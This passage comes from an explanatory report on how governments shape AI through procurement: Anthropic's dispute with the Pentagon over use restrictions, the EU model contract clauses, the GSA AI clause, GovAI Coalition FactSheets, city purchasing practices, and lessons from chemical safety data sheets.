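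Anthropic asked the Pentagon to accept only two restrictions, much less than its standard policy requires, but the Pentagon would not accept even those. The version of the policy in force in November 2026 bans all weapons development, "battlefield management" and many kinds of surveillance.

A democratic government can reasonably object to such restrictions. Legislators and courts decide what the military may do, and voters can replace the legislators, whereas nobody elected Anthropic. Klyman raised a similar concern in 2024 about companies deciding alone how people may use a general-purpose technology. However, laws written before these systems existed may permit uses that legislators never considered. A supplier can also normally decline work it considers dangerous, and a customer that dislikes its terms can buy elsewhere.

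The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The designation restricted defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic had tried to restrict how the Pentagon used its technology, and as a result it stood to lose much more than one contract. The government also proposed a standard clause that would override AI suppliers' own terms in many federal purchases.

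Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal grounds, and the courts reached different results:

- On 27 August 2026, a federal judge in California struck down one designation. The judge called it "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.
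- On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further challenge.

The September ruling left the restrictions on the military and its contractors in place. Anthropic had kept its two limits only by losing the Pentagon as a customer, and the limits do not stop the Pentagon from using another developer's model for the same purposes. The ruling concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier, so it did not settle whether a developer could enforce a use restriction that the Pentagon had signed.

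## Model clauses for governments that buy AI

A government that buys AI can set conditions for the developer, much as a developer sets conditions for its customers through a use policy. One way is to use model clauses, which are published wording for others to put into their own contracts. These clauses can bind suppliers that no law covers, because suppliers accept them to win the sale.

A city might buy benefits software only if caseworkers can override the AI's recommendations. A software company that wants the contract adds an override button. If offering the button to every customer costs the company $20,000 a year and maintaining a second version without it costs $50,000, the company will give the button to every customer, even those who never asked for it. The company may also have built its software on another developer's language model. If the clause flows down to suppliers, the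 company must impose the city's conditions on that developer, although the developer has never dealt with the city.

Both effects have limits. A supplier can store one government's data separately without changing anything for its other customers, whereas a rule about how to train a model affects everyone who uses that model. Flow-down also requires bargaining power. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The company gets its AI through a click-through agreement that it can't negotiate. It can promise the government that its AI provider will follow a clause, but it can't make the provider comply.

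### From Amsterdam to the European Commission

The European clauses began in Amsterdam, which wrote standard terms for buying algorithmic systems in 2018. Jeroen Naves of the law firm Pels Rijcken used them as the basis for a European draft. His *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) took most of its duties from the AI Act, which was still under negotiation. After the Act passed, the Commission's network of public buyers released an updated set in March 2025. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes a full version for high-risk systems, a light version for others, and a commentary.

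The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The clauses let the buyer itself enforce similar duties for these systems. The light version goes further than the Act by applying some of these duties to systems not classed as high-risk. Naves suggested that public bodies could also use the clauses for simple rule-based software if its effects on people justified it.

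### What the human oversight clause requires

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) cover human oversight in Article 7. The supplier has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Before delivery, it must take measures that enable the people in charge to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
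- remain aware that they may come to trust its output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The buyer can add specific measures in Annex F, which contains only a heading and a request to describe them. The paragraph that makes Annex F binding is optional. The city buying benefits software might require the screen to hide the AI's recommendation until the caseworker has entered an assessment, and the system to record every override. An auditor could check both in an afternoon. If the city leaves the annex out, the two sides may have to argue over whether the software enabled caseworkers "as appropriate and proportionate".

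To prove a breach, the city could start with the logs that Article 5 requires the system to keep. If the logs record 3 overrides in 10,000 cases, the recommendations may be excellent, the caseworkers may trust them too much, or the button may be hard to find. To find out which, the city can audit the supplier under Article 20, once a year and after any substantial change to the system. It can demand the supplier's records, interview staff and visit the premises. The city pays for the audit, but not for the supplier's time if the audit uncovers a breach. The city then writes a report, which it may publish, and sets a deadline for repairs. A supplier that misses the deadline is in default.

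The wording has some flaws. Read literally, Article 20 requires repairs only when the supplier has broken "this article", which is about audits, even though the audit report covers the whole agreement. Article 13 requires the supplier to correct any failure it has reason to know about, but it has no comparable procedure for putting the supplier in default. Article 7 refers to "either one or both of the following types of measures" but lists no types. The sentence follows the wording of the AI Act, which lists two. The definition of a system's intended purpose refers readers to Annex B, which is about datasets, although the buyer describes the purpose in Annex A. The 2023 draft contained the same reference.

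A court could probably work out what the drafters meant. But lawyers copied errors like these from one bond contract to the next, and a city that pastes in the European clauses will copy these errors too.

### Blank annexes

The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses leave the hard technical choices to the buyer. He called the 2023 version an "empty regulatory shell". The clauses' article on accuracy and security refers to two annexes, one blank and the other almost blank, and the 2025 update did not fill them in.

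Sanchez-Graells expects buyers to fill these gaps by citing industry standards, negotiating with the supplier, or asking bidders to propose their own accuracy levels. In each case, the buyer accepts rules that someone else wrote. A few highly skilled public bodies could write demanding annexes, but they would hardly need the template. The others may believe that adding the clauses has dealt with the risks.

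The drafters never intended the clauses to work on their own. Naves described them as a voluntary schedule to a fuller contract, and told public bodies to judge case by case whether they were sufficient and proportionate. This makes sense because no single accuracy level could suit both software that reads parking permits and software that looks for benefit fraud, and any figure set in Brussels would soon be out of date. A small town that copies the clauses gets audit rights, logs and technical documentation that it might not have thought to request.

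The criticism is therefore fair for only some clauses. The audit clause works as published, and Sanchez-Graells himself finds some of the description of human oversight useful. The accuracy clause sets no required level of accuracy until someone fills in the annex. Sanchez-Graells proposes a library of well-developed options for each annex, which would help buyers who know what their system is for but not how to specify it. He also wants an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI, since he doubts that contracts alone are enough.

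Some of the content did change in 2025, though he says that none of it really did. Quality management and a pre-delivery check that the system meets the requirements were optional in the 2023 high-risk draft but are standard in the 2025 version. The 2023 draft also required the supplier to have "reasonably" judged the remaining risks acceptable. The 2025 version omits "reasonably", which may make it harder for a buyer to challenge the supplier's judgement.

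### Use by private companies

Private companies can also copy the clauses. The lawyer Wall writes in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses are "rapidly becoming a reliable source of best practice standards" for private AI contracts, but gives no figures or examples. The Commission's page on the clauses does not include the number of public bodies that have used them. The 2025 text is, by its own description, a working document that does not reflect an official position.

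Wall considers even the light version excessive for many purchases, such as a tool that writes marketing copy. He suggests that vendors could meet some requirements with their existing security terms or quality certificate. This saves duplicate work, but it also lets a vendor accept a clause without doing anything new. Only the high-risk version contains detailed audit terms, according to Wall, so a buyer that uses the light version will find it harder to prove a breach.

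### Washington asks for model cards

The American clauses grew instead out of a July 2025 executive order that required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office implemented the order in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The office told agencies to put both principles into contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The memo does not apply to national security systems.

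Agencies that invite bids for a language model must now ask for at least four things:

- the acceptable use policy;
- a model card, system card or data card, or some combination of them;
- guidance for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

Agencies can also ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. The memo tells them to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem.

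This memo made documents that developers had published voluntarily part of federal purchasing. But it requires no particular headings in the cards and says only that they "often" include identified risks and test scores, so a vendor can send whatever card it already has, with the usual gaps. Many vendors are resellers, and the memo acknowledges that they depend on the developer's willingness to provide information. An agency may use the documents to compare bids more broadly only if its invitation to bidders includes the relevant criteria.

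Mitchell's team designed the model card largely to show how well a model worked for different groups of people, but federal agencies now use it to help judge political neutrality. The original template has no section on political neutrality.

### One department's version

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) implemented the memo in May with its own clause. Contractors must provide the use policy and other documents, describe known failures, and give advance notice of changes likely to affect the model's safety. They must also test for political and demographic bias and recheck the system at least once a year unless the department specifies otherwise. If a contractor fails to fix a breach in time, the department can withhold payment or suspend the relevant functions.

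One of the tests compares a model's answers to paired prompts. A tester might ask for the best case for a tax rise and then the best case against it, and compare the answers' length, tone and quality. The clause doesn't specify how large a difference counts as bias. It also leaves unclear who writes the tests, which it describes as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites".

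The clause applies to subcontractors at every tier. It does not yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories and other sites, because the department found applying the policy to research too complicated.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the federal government can use, so a clause in its contracts can reach far more suppliers than a clause in one department's. The GSA published the first draft of its AI clause in March 2026 and a revised draft on 17 June, and took comments on the revision until 3 August. The final clause took effect on 19 October.

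*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two versions of the clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (by the law firm Wiley) describe the third.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
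| **Scope** | AI that a contractor provides or uses under the contract | Language models that process government data, except in common products such as word processors | Products the government buys in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| **Flow-down** | Contractor answers for every AI service provider | Separate clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Applies to subcontractors that handle government data |
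| **Conflict with the supplier's terms** | GSA's clause prevails | GSA's clause prevails | GSA's clause prevails |
| **Political neutrality** | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Contractor must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |

The most drastic provision of GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have barred a system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The draft would also have let the government use a system for "any lawful Government purpose", a condition that Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) links to Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. M-26-04 required agencies to ask suppliers for their use policies, but the draft would have let agencies ignore much of those policies.

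This broke with GSA's usual practice. According to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, the agency's contracts normally include the supplier's own commercial licence terms. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) points out that the March draft would have overridden even terms the government had already accepted.

### What suppliers objected to

The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell to the federal government, supported the March draft's underlying aim. But many suppliers thought the draft covered too much, and GSA made large changes in June. It removed the ban on refusals, limited the government's licence to the work described in the contract, and replaced an outright ban on foreign AI with a duty to use models under American control as much as possible.

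Although the June draft was narrower in some respects, Pullin and colleagues note that it applied to all GSA contracts, while the March draft was tied to one large contract programme. Its neutrality rule was also stricter, because contractors could no longer defend themselves by showing that they had made commercially reasonable efforts.

GSA had also tried to make flow-down more precise by dividing the supply chain into four roles. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that a contractor would have had to work out which role each of its AI suppliers played and apply the matching clause. Some suppliers might not have known they were supporting a federal contract. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may have no contract with the companies using their models.

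The chip maker Nvidia argued in its comment that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted this approach. It dropped the four roles, and the final clause flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data. This makes sense for protecting data, because a developer that never receives the government's data can't leak it. It makes less sense for safety, because a developer decides how to train and test a model whether or not it sees a customer's data. A rule about testing would therefore need to cover the developer.

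The main contractor must now use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, a stricter duty than the "due diligence" required in the June draft. It can demonstrate compliance with copies of the flow-down terms, statements from subcontractors and records of its own checks. These documents show that each company in the chain agreed to the clause, but not that any of them followed it.

GSA broadened the clause to cover document and office software that has a language model as a material feature, which the June draft had partly exempted. The clause does not cover AI that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

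### Adding the clause to contracts

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Will reports that contracting officers could use it in new contracts immediately and add it to existing ones at their discretion. GSA also planned to include it in a November update to its Multiple Award Schedule, the contract programme for which it had written the March draft. According to Bradley (2026), GSA makes such an update by sending all existing suppliers the same modification, which they have 60 days to accept. In April, Bradley warned that companies accepting the March draft without analysing it would probably lose their chance to negotiate.

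Many suppliers could adopt the clause within a few months, and some will probably sign it with little thought. It is too early to tell whether suppliers have changed their products.

Private buyers may copy this clause too. The blogger Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends borrowing its structure because it combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and a right to test it. Zava warns private buyers not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. Without it, a buyer may get only the notice, which is the cheapest part for a supplier to provide.

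### The same route for different norms

The European and American clauses reach suppliers in much the same way but promote different norms. The European clauses promote human oversight and respect for fundamental rights, while GSA's promotes data protection and political neutrality. GSA's clause also has some safety content, such as a requirement that suppliers report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards. But in March, GSA drafted a version of the clause meant to override restrictions that developers had adopted partly for safety. If that draft had become final and been widely adopted, it would have set back those restrictions.

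The two main norms in GSA's clause are also difficult to enforce, for opposite reasons. Both drafts banned suppliers from training their models on government data. This rule is clear, but an agency can't see a supplier's training runs, so it depends heavily on the supplier's word. The March draft, for instance, called for written certification that the supplier had deleted the data at the end of the contract. Political neutrality is easier to test from outside, because an agency can send a model thousands of questions and examine the answers, but it is hard to decide which answers are neutral.

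GSA has partly backed away from that question. The final clause no longer lists the "unbiased AI principles", but still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomes the change, which she says reflects how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and reject the supplier. Since the government can suspend a model at any time, a cautious supplier might adjust its model's answers to suit the current administration without waiting for a complaint.

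A supplier could make that adjustment only in the version it sells to the government, or in the underlying model that all its customers use, because the final clause mentions how a supplier designs, trains and configures its model. The policy may well change, since M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and GSA can withdraw its clause. A change in configuration would then be easy to reverse. Retraining a model is much more expensive, so changes that suppliers make through training could outlast the clause and affect customers who have never seen it.

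## Questionnaires and impact assessment forms in public purchasing

A government has to know what an AI product does and how well it works before it can write useful contract terms for it. The simplest way to find out is to ask the vendor. The GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, which adapts the model card for public buyers, is one of the most widely used sets of questions in American state and local government.

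San José had struggled to get answers from vendors on its own, so the GovAI Coalition tried to make the questions a shared expectation. According to slides from an early coalition meeting, a majority of the members present would approve the form, and the members would then say publicly that they expected it from vendors. Agencies could choose whether to formally adopt it. This made the coalition easy to join, but adoption was optional, so the number of members doesn't show how many agencies send out the form.

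The GovAI Coalition had more than 150 member agencies in March 2024, according to a Carnegie Endowment publication, one of whose authors worked for San José on AI issues. The coalition says its membership passed 500 within about a year of its first meeting. By April 2026 membership had passed 900, and San José's city council voted to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit* reports that being a city project had limited the coalition's ability to grow and raise money.

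The GovAI Coalition brought in vendors through a public registry where agencies across the country could find their products. Companies that signed up through an early intake form, *General Vendor Information*, pledged to "complete and maintain" a FactSheet for each AI system they intended to sell to governments. For membership, the coalition's *Join the Coalition*, which lists over 600 agencies, says only that companies are "encouraged" to submit FactSheets. But Kuehnert and colleagues report that submitting one has in practice become an initial requirement for vendors that want to join the coalition or sell to its members. It can't be a requirement for selling to every member, since each agency decides whether to ask for a FactSheet.

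In August 2025, the GovAI Coalition had over 850 member agencies and advertised "50+" submitted FactSheets. Agencies had joined much faster than vendors had filed public answers, although we shouldn't expect the two numbers to match, because one FactSheet can serve every agency considering a product.

### What vendors wrote

Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and scored 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers scored each answer separately and then settled their disagreements. Their rubric came from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, and gives 1 point for minimal disclosure, 2 for partial and 3 for substantive.

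Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for. On training data and on performance, more than half got the lowest score. Only 7 earned full marks on training data, and none did on performance. Vendors' answers about how they governed their own AI were also poor. Some left the question about their responsible AI strategy blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still "in progress".

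The following answers come from real FactSheets:

| Subject | Weak answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The vendor of an object detection system says it collected its data "with proprietary methods" and exceeded best practice (1 point) | The vendor of a writing assistant says it trains on a random sample of text from free personal accounts, after removing identifying details (3 points) |
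| Performance | The vendor of a workplace chatbot claims "high accuracy based on internal validation tests" (1 point) | The vendor of a workplace chatbot says 79.5% of answers are correct and address the question, against a target of 90% (2 points) |

The better answer about training data suggests that text staff enter through free accounts could be used for training, so a city may want to pay for business accounts.

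The 79.5% figure is harder to use because the vendor didn't describe the test. The margin of error would be about 5.6 percentage points if the chatbot answered 200 randomly chosen questions, and about 1.8 if it answered 2,000. A city would also need to know whether the questions resembled those its own staff would ask. Still, this vendor admitted that its product was missing its target, which most of the other vendors avoided doing.

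The form's layout makes it easy to fill in a box without answering every question in it. In the GovAI Coalition template, the performance box contains three questions: which metrics the vendor uses, how well the system currently does on them, and how users can monitor it. A vendor that writes only "accuracy" has answered only the first, and most of the vendors that gave no results did roughly this. The training data box also combines several questions, four in all. Giving each question its own box, and having some boxes accept only a number, would make the omissions obvious.

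### Why vendors say so little

In the interviews, vendors gave several reasons for withholding information. The coalition makes completed FactSheets public, and vendors expect that public-records laws could expose anything else they write to a government. One complained that "everything's FOIAed", meaning competitors can get it under freedom of information law. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Small companies worried most because they have few lawyers to advise them on what is safe to publish.

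Many vendors build their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and can't see how its developer trained it. Some proposed adding standard answers for the most common models, because "everyone is using GPT".

The public registry encourages vendors to treat the form as an advertisement. One vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. The completed forms include a promise to "revolutionize government operations", and one vendor answered the question about performance by claiming a 70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time. Some buyers want this kind of answer. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how a product would solve the city's problem.

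The registry therefore encourages small vendors to fill in the form but reveal little in it. One remedy would be to split the form into a public part on the product's purpose and a confidential part on test results and training data. This would work only where public-records law lets the agency withhold the second part.

These explanations account for the poor answers on training data better than for the missing test results. Competitors can't learn how a product works from an accuracy figure. A vendor that knows nothing about GPT-4's training data can still test its own chatbot on a few hundred questions from a city's staff. Vendors without results may have run no tests, or run tests that went badly, and either would be hard to admit to an interviewer. Kuehnert and colleagues deliberately avoid inferring motives from the forms.

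The coalition's check for completeness does little to correct this. Each agency has to judge the quality of the answers itself, and many have nobody with the technical knowledge to do so.

### Does the form start a useful conversation?

Kuehnert and colleagues think agencies should treat the FactSheet as the start of a relationship with the vendor, rather than expect it to show whether a product is good enough. The agency would follow up on vague answers, and the vendor would reveal more as it came to trust the agency. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city could ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system.

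TechBetter's *New research*, a summary of the study by one of its co-authors, advises agencies to judge a FactSheet by whether it is informative enough to start a conversation. It advises vendors to use the FactSheet to show that they would be good to work with.

This is a sensible way to use a form with so many gaps, and asking a follow-up question takes a city almost no effort. But the study has little evidence that vendors disclose more later. The researchers scored each FactSheet once and did not follow vendors over time, so their support for the idea comes mostly from interviews. One vendor, a one-person company that sold an AI governance platform, said that companies that share more get better opportunities in state and local government, but it also worried about its answers reaching competitors.

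An agency employee gave the most specific example, recalling a vendor that "felt safe in the relationship" and did its best with the form, although "their answer wasn't perfect". This suggests that a friendly approach can persuade a vendor to try, but we can't tell from it whether a better answer followed.

The interviewees probably believed in the process, since they had chosen to join the coalition or came from agencies evaluating AI. The researchers volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which gave them unusual access but may have inclined them towards a constructive conclusion. They acknowledge that their participants were relatively motivated and that interviews may not reflect what organisations do.

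Researchers could test the idea by comparing a vendor's first FactSheet with its latest version, since vendors in the registry pledged to maintain them. They could also compare the FactSheet with everything the agency had on file when it signed the contract. If the conversation between vendor and agency works, those files should contain test results that were missing from the form.

Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base any quality certification on the FactSheet alone, and suggest that agencies add independent audits, trials and their own tests. The interviewers had asked participants about a badge that would reward vendors for better FactSheets. Such a badge could easily reward good writing, as the NeurIPS checklist assistant did.

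### Purchases that bypass the form

A questionnaire can help only if someone sends it. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024, when the FactSheet was new. They found that cities buy AI under long-standing rules they wrote for everything from pencils to school buses.

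In a formal purchase, a city publishes a request for proposals, vendors respond, staff score the proposals, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. Questions from the FactSheet fit easily into the request. Most of the cities planned to use only the questions that mattered most to them.

But a lot of AI reaches city staff in other ways. Employees can use a government purchasing card to buy cheap tools if the price is below a set limit, and they can sign up for free ones. Some vendors donate their products. A city can also "piggyback" on a contract another government has signed, often without renegotiating the terms. And vendors add AI features to software the city bought years ago. In these cases there may be no request for proposals to put the questions in.

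Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI outside the formal process. They base this on interviews rather than a count of purchases, so the true share is unknown, and their sample leaned towards large cities. Even a rough estimate matters for measuring adoption, because a city that sends the FactSheet with every formal purchase looks like a full adopter but may have no answers about most of the AI its staff use.

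The price limits are meant to direct scrutiny towards the riskiest purchases, on the assumption that these are the expensive ones. The limits don't work well for AI. One city ran a generative AI trial for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to the company behind it.

The GovAI Coalition's shared contracts may also spread gaps in what cities ask of vendors. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) describes the coalition's AI Contract Hub, which offers agencies contract templates and cooperative agreements. Sharing contracts saves small cities a great deal of work and can spread good terms. But if the first city never asked for test results, the cities that reuse its contract may not ask either.

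Three of the seven cities had created a separate AI review, which staff request before acquiring a tool by any route. One city built the review into the online system that handles all its purchases, so it was fairly confident of catching every AI product. In a city where departments buy software independently, reviewers may not learn about a tool until people are already using it.

### What happened when cities asked

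Many vendors cited intellectual property to avoid completing FactSheets, and some would not say how accurate their systems were for different demographic groups. Others volunteered nothing, and in one chatbot purchase the risk of false answers never came up because nobody at the city had thought to ask.

A vendor told a city's IT director that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". The city required an AI review before any purchase, and its policy treated that answer as unacceptable, so she turned the product down. Reviewers in other cities got the same kind of answer but had no power to stop the purchase, and many of those purchases went ahead. This difference in authority fits the research on diversity measures, where putting someone in charge worked best.

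One example also supports the idea of disclosure as a conversation. When a vendor of autonomous drones disclosed its system's limitations, the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of settings where they were less accurate. This is better evidence than general statements about trust because the information led to a specific change. However, Johnson and colleagues heard far more stories of uncooperative vendors.

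A city can gain more from conversations with a vendor before it signs a contract, because the vendor has much less reason to answer difficult questions after the sale. Cities had to sign a contract before they could try products behind a paywall, and they often didn't renegotiate it later. When problems appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. A city that plans to learn more over time therefore needs a contract that includes the important answers or gives it a right to them.

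Even a complete answer can be hard for a city to judge. A privacy specialist whose city asked vendors for performance figures said of the replies, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" The FactSheet sets no minimum scores, and the coalition leaves each agency to set its own. A small city would probably benefit more from a recommended minimum for common products, such as translation software, than from another open question.

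### Forms about AI already in use

Some governments also ask about AI that no one examined at the time of purchase. California state contractors sign the Department of General Services' *GenAI Reporting and Factsheet* (2024) to confirm that they have reported any generative AI they use in the contract. They must submit a new form if they find more, so the requirement covers features added later.

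The signature makes California's form a self-attestation, which the state can cite if the statement turns out to be false. The FactSheet template has no signature line. But in California's main question about harm, the contractor must explain how the system is "not adversely affecting" decisions on matters such as housing, jobs and health care, wording that encourages reassurance. The FactSheet's question about which biases a product exhibits implies that there are some, so a general denial is harder to give.

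San Francisco's administrative code requires city departments, as well as vendors, to answer 22 standard questions about AI in use, and the city publishes the results in its *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*. Such an inventory can include free tools and borrowed contracts if departments know about them and declare them.

The United Kingdom has a national version, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Public bodies use it to publicly describe an algorithmic tool, including what it does and why they use it. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that public bodies had published only 33 records by that January. The requirement had no deadline or penalty, and it seems to have had a weak effect at first. Calculating a compliance rate from this count would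 require a complete list of the tools that needed a record.

Canadian federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people, and they must publish the results. The questionnaire adds up points for risk and places the system at one of four levels. Each level has its own requirements, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. The answers therefore have consequences even if no member of the public reads them, unlike answers on the FactSheet.

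Accuracy is especially important because the department that fills in the form also benefits from a low score. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. The third level starts above 50%, so with this reduction a system that scores 55% would drop to the second level, where the rules no longer require a person to make the final decision. If the department had exaggerated its precautions, people affected by the system would have weaker precautions than the form claimed and no guarantee that a person makes the final decision.

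## Chemical safety data sheets and surgical checklists

AI forms are too new to show what happens to a template document after decades of routine use, but chemical safety data sheets and surgical checklists have longer records. Companies that sell hazardous chemicals send the data sheets to their customers, and surgical teams around the world go through the checklists during operations. Inspectors and researchers have compared both documents with what people do in practice.

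### Sixteen sections about a chemical

In the European Union, a safety data sheet has 16 mandatory sections, including the supplier's contact details, the hazards, the ingredients, protective equipment, toxicity and effects on the environment. Suppose a cleaning company buys a drain cleaner. Its safety manager uses the sheet to assess the risk to staff, as the law requires, and to choose gloves and goggles. The cleaners' safety depends on the sheet even if they never see it.

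The safety data sheet spread mainly through law. The European sheet for mixtures dates from 1991, according to the *Safer Chemicals Podcast* from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which coordinates national inspectors. The European rules follow a harmonised system published by the United Nations. American rules also require a sheet for hazardous chemicals at work.

In an early audit, *Assessment of the accuracy of material safety data sheets*, Kolp, Williams and Burtan had an industrial hygienist and an occupational physician review 150 sheets. Most gave adequate first-aid advice, but slightly less than half had accurate information on protective equipment or correct exposure limits. More recently, a campaign group checked over 650 American sheets and found inaccurate hazard warnings in 30%, according to BlueGreen Alliance's *New Analysis Finds 30% of Chemical Safety Data Sheets Tested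 Include Inaccurate*. The group had picked chemicals whose hazards at least three official bodies agreed on, so the suppliers could easily have looked them up.

### What European inspectors found

European inspectors have checked far more sheets:

| Inspections | Sample | Headline result |
|---|---|---|
| About 2004 | Not given | 48% non-compliant |
| 2011–12 | About 4,500 sheets, 29 countries | 52% defective |
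| 2023 | Over 2,500 sheets, 28 countries | 35% non-compliant |

The inspector who led the 2023 campaign advises taking the improvement "with a pinch of salt", because the rules and the focus of the checks had changed. The improvement is also probably smaller than it looks. The summary of ECHA's *Forum REACH-EN-FORCE 2 Project Report* (2013) gives the 52% as a share of sheets, but the detailed results record deficient sheets at 580 of 1,112 companies, which is also 52%. Inspectors checked about four sheets per company, and one bad sheet would make a company count as deficient, so the share of deficient sheets was probably lower than 52%.

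Suppliers are much better at providing safety data sheets than at filling them in correctly. In 2011–12, 97% of companies had the required sheets on site, up from 87% in the previous campaign. In 2023, suppliers failed to provide a sheet in about 4% of cases, and 13% of sheets lacked some required element, but 27% contained information that inspectors considered incorrect or implausible.

A smaller exercise shows why checking for blank boxes isn't enough. For ECHA's *Report on Improvement of Quality of SDS* (2019), inspectors in 12 countries checked 197 sheets section by section, though the sample was not necessarily representative. Of the 166 sheets they checked for toxicological effects, 63 had a problem. Only 8 of those gave no information, while the other 55 gave inadequate information. Blanks were the main problem elsewhere. Two-thirds of the sheets had no adequate entry for uses the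 supplier advises against, nearly always because the entry was missing, though the legal requirement is somewhat ambiguous.

Some defects in 2023 concerned new requirements. For example, 67% of the sheets that had to cover nano-sized particles did not do so adequately. But inspectors also found the same mistakes as decades earlier, including wrong hazard classifications and incomplete advice on protective equipment.

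Inspections rarely lead to penalties for suppliers. In the 2011–12 campaign, inspectors found 789 companies in breach of the chemicals rules. They gave advice to 69% of them, fined eight companies and filed criminal complaints against four. In 2023, they again relied mostly on written advice. Advice helps a supplier that misunderstood the rules, but it gives others little reason to check a sheet before an inspector does.

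### How errors pass down the supply chain

A paint maker may buy a solvent, a pigment and a preservative from three companies. It classifies the paint's hazards using each ingredient's concentration and the hazard classification on the supplier's sheet. If the solvent's sheet understates a hazard, the paint's sheet may too. The label would then carry the wrong warning, and an employer who buys the paint may choose the wrong gloves.

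This can happen even if nobody along the chain is careless. The paint maker may not have a laboratory to test the solvent, and the supplier presumably knows the product better. Copying is also cheaper than testing. ECHA's 2019 report describes how suppliers copied faults from their own safety assessments into the sheets they sent to customers, and how wrong toxicity data for single ingredients led to mistakes in classifying mixtures.

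Mixtures with many ingredients are especially vulnerable. If each ingredient's sheet independently has a chance *p* of being wrong, a mixture of *n* ingredients has at least one wrong input with probability

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With an invented error rate of 5% per ingredient and ten ingredients, the chance of at least one error is 40%. Many of these errors would make no difference to the final classification, but the paint maker can't tell which ones matter without knowing the right values. In a separate campaign, inspectors found that 44% of hazardous mixtures broke classification and labelling rules (ECHA, *44 % of hazardous mixtures not compliant with classification and labelling obligations*, 2019).

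Copying can also make a correct sheet misleading. Suppliers of engineered nanomaterials often reuse the sheet for the bulk material, although very small particles can behave differently. *NanoSafe III* cites a review of 67 sheets for commercial nanomaterials that rated 36% unreliable. A correction reaches users less reliably than the original error, since someone has to send out the new version. In 2023, about 19% of suppliers had no special routine for updating sheets and sending them to recent customers.

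A careful reader can catch some errors without a laboratory. In 6 of 182 sheets, the product had an extreme pH but the supplier had not classified it accordingly. Software could flag contradictions like this, and ECHA recommends building such checks into the programs companies use to write sheets. But a wrong value the supplier has copied into every section would pass these checks.

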